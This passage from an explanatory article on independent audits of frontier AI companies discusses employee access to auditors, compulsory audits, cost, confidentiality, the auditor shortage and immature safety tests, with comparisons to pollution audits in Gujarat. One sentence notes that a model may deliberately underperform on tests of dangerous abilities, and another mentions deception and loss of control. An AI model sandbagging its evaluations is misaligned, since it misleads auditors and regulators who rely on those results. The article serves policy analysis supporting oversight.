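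Clear written permission for employees to speak with auditors would help both sides. Anthropic's agreement with METR already allows employees to share confidential information with the reviewers. At level 1, Brundage and colleagues include interviews with key staff. From level 2 they include a wider range of employees, and at the highest levels they want protected channels for whistleblowers. An auditor who can speak to employees only with the company's approval will have trouble finding out what the company left out of its documents.

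### Should audits be compulsory?

Companies with the most to hide can decline voluntary audits, just as they can decline to report voluntarily. California's legislature took up the idea of independent verification organisations (IVOs) in 2026, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. The main objections to compulsory audits are that they cost too much, expose secrets, need auditors who don't exist and rely on tests that don't work well enough.

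Cost is the weakest objection for the largest companies. A $1 million level 2 audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for most of the duties in California's law. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might give up on launching a product. Governments could exempt small companies or require only level 1. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system in Gujarat cost an extra $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but nobody has a comparable estimate for AI.

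The objection about secrecy is more serious. A stolen set of model weights could be worth billions, and an auditor who works for several competitors might carry ideas from one to another. But companies already show confidential material to financial auditors and potential buyers, and an AI auditor could likewise work on the company's premises and computers. Some technical methods also let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights, and without the company seeing the questions. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried one such method, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

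METR's work at OpenAI shows that a company can give outsiders sensitive records under controlled conditions. But the rules that protected OpenAI's secrets also gave the company power over what the public could read. One solution would be to send the full report to a regulator bound by confidentiality and let an arbitrator settle disputes about the public version.

The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI. Many other experts hold shares in the companies they would audit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already allows for the shortage by requiring outside evaluation only if a company can find someone qualified.

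A small pool of auditors also makes the Gujarat system harder to copy. The researchers had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and more of them wanted work than there were factories to assign. If only three organisations can test whether a model can help with biological weapons, choosing one at random does little to stop a company from building favourable relationships with all three. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and letting specialists work under a lead auditor. They warn that a sudden legal requirement for audits could otherwise produce many rushed, low-quality ones.

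Tests of AI models are immature, which is a good reason to be modest about what an audit can conclude. Gujarat's auditors could compare their measurements with legal limits, such as 150 milligrams of soot and dust per cubic metre of chimney gas, but there are no agreed limits for deception or loss of control in AI. A model may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. These problems affect a company's own tests just as much, so they don't justify leaving the testing to the company alone.

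An auditor can also answer some important questions without a perfect test. It can check whether the company ran the tests it described, whether it left out bad results, and whether it released the model it tested. A government could start with those questions and leave broader judgements about safety until the tests improve.

Paying AI auditors for accuracy would be riskier than it was for pollution auditors in Gujarat. The colleges there could measure pollution directly, so an auditor's agreement with them was a reasonable sign of honesty. But two AI laboratories that used the same flawed test would also agree, and both would earn the bonus even if their results were wrong.
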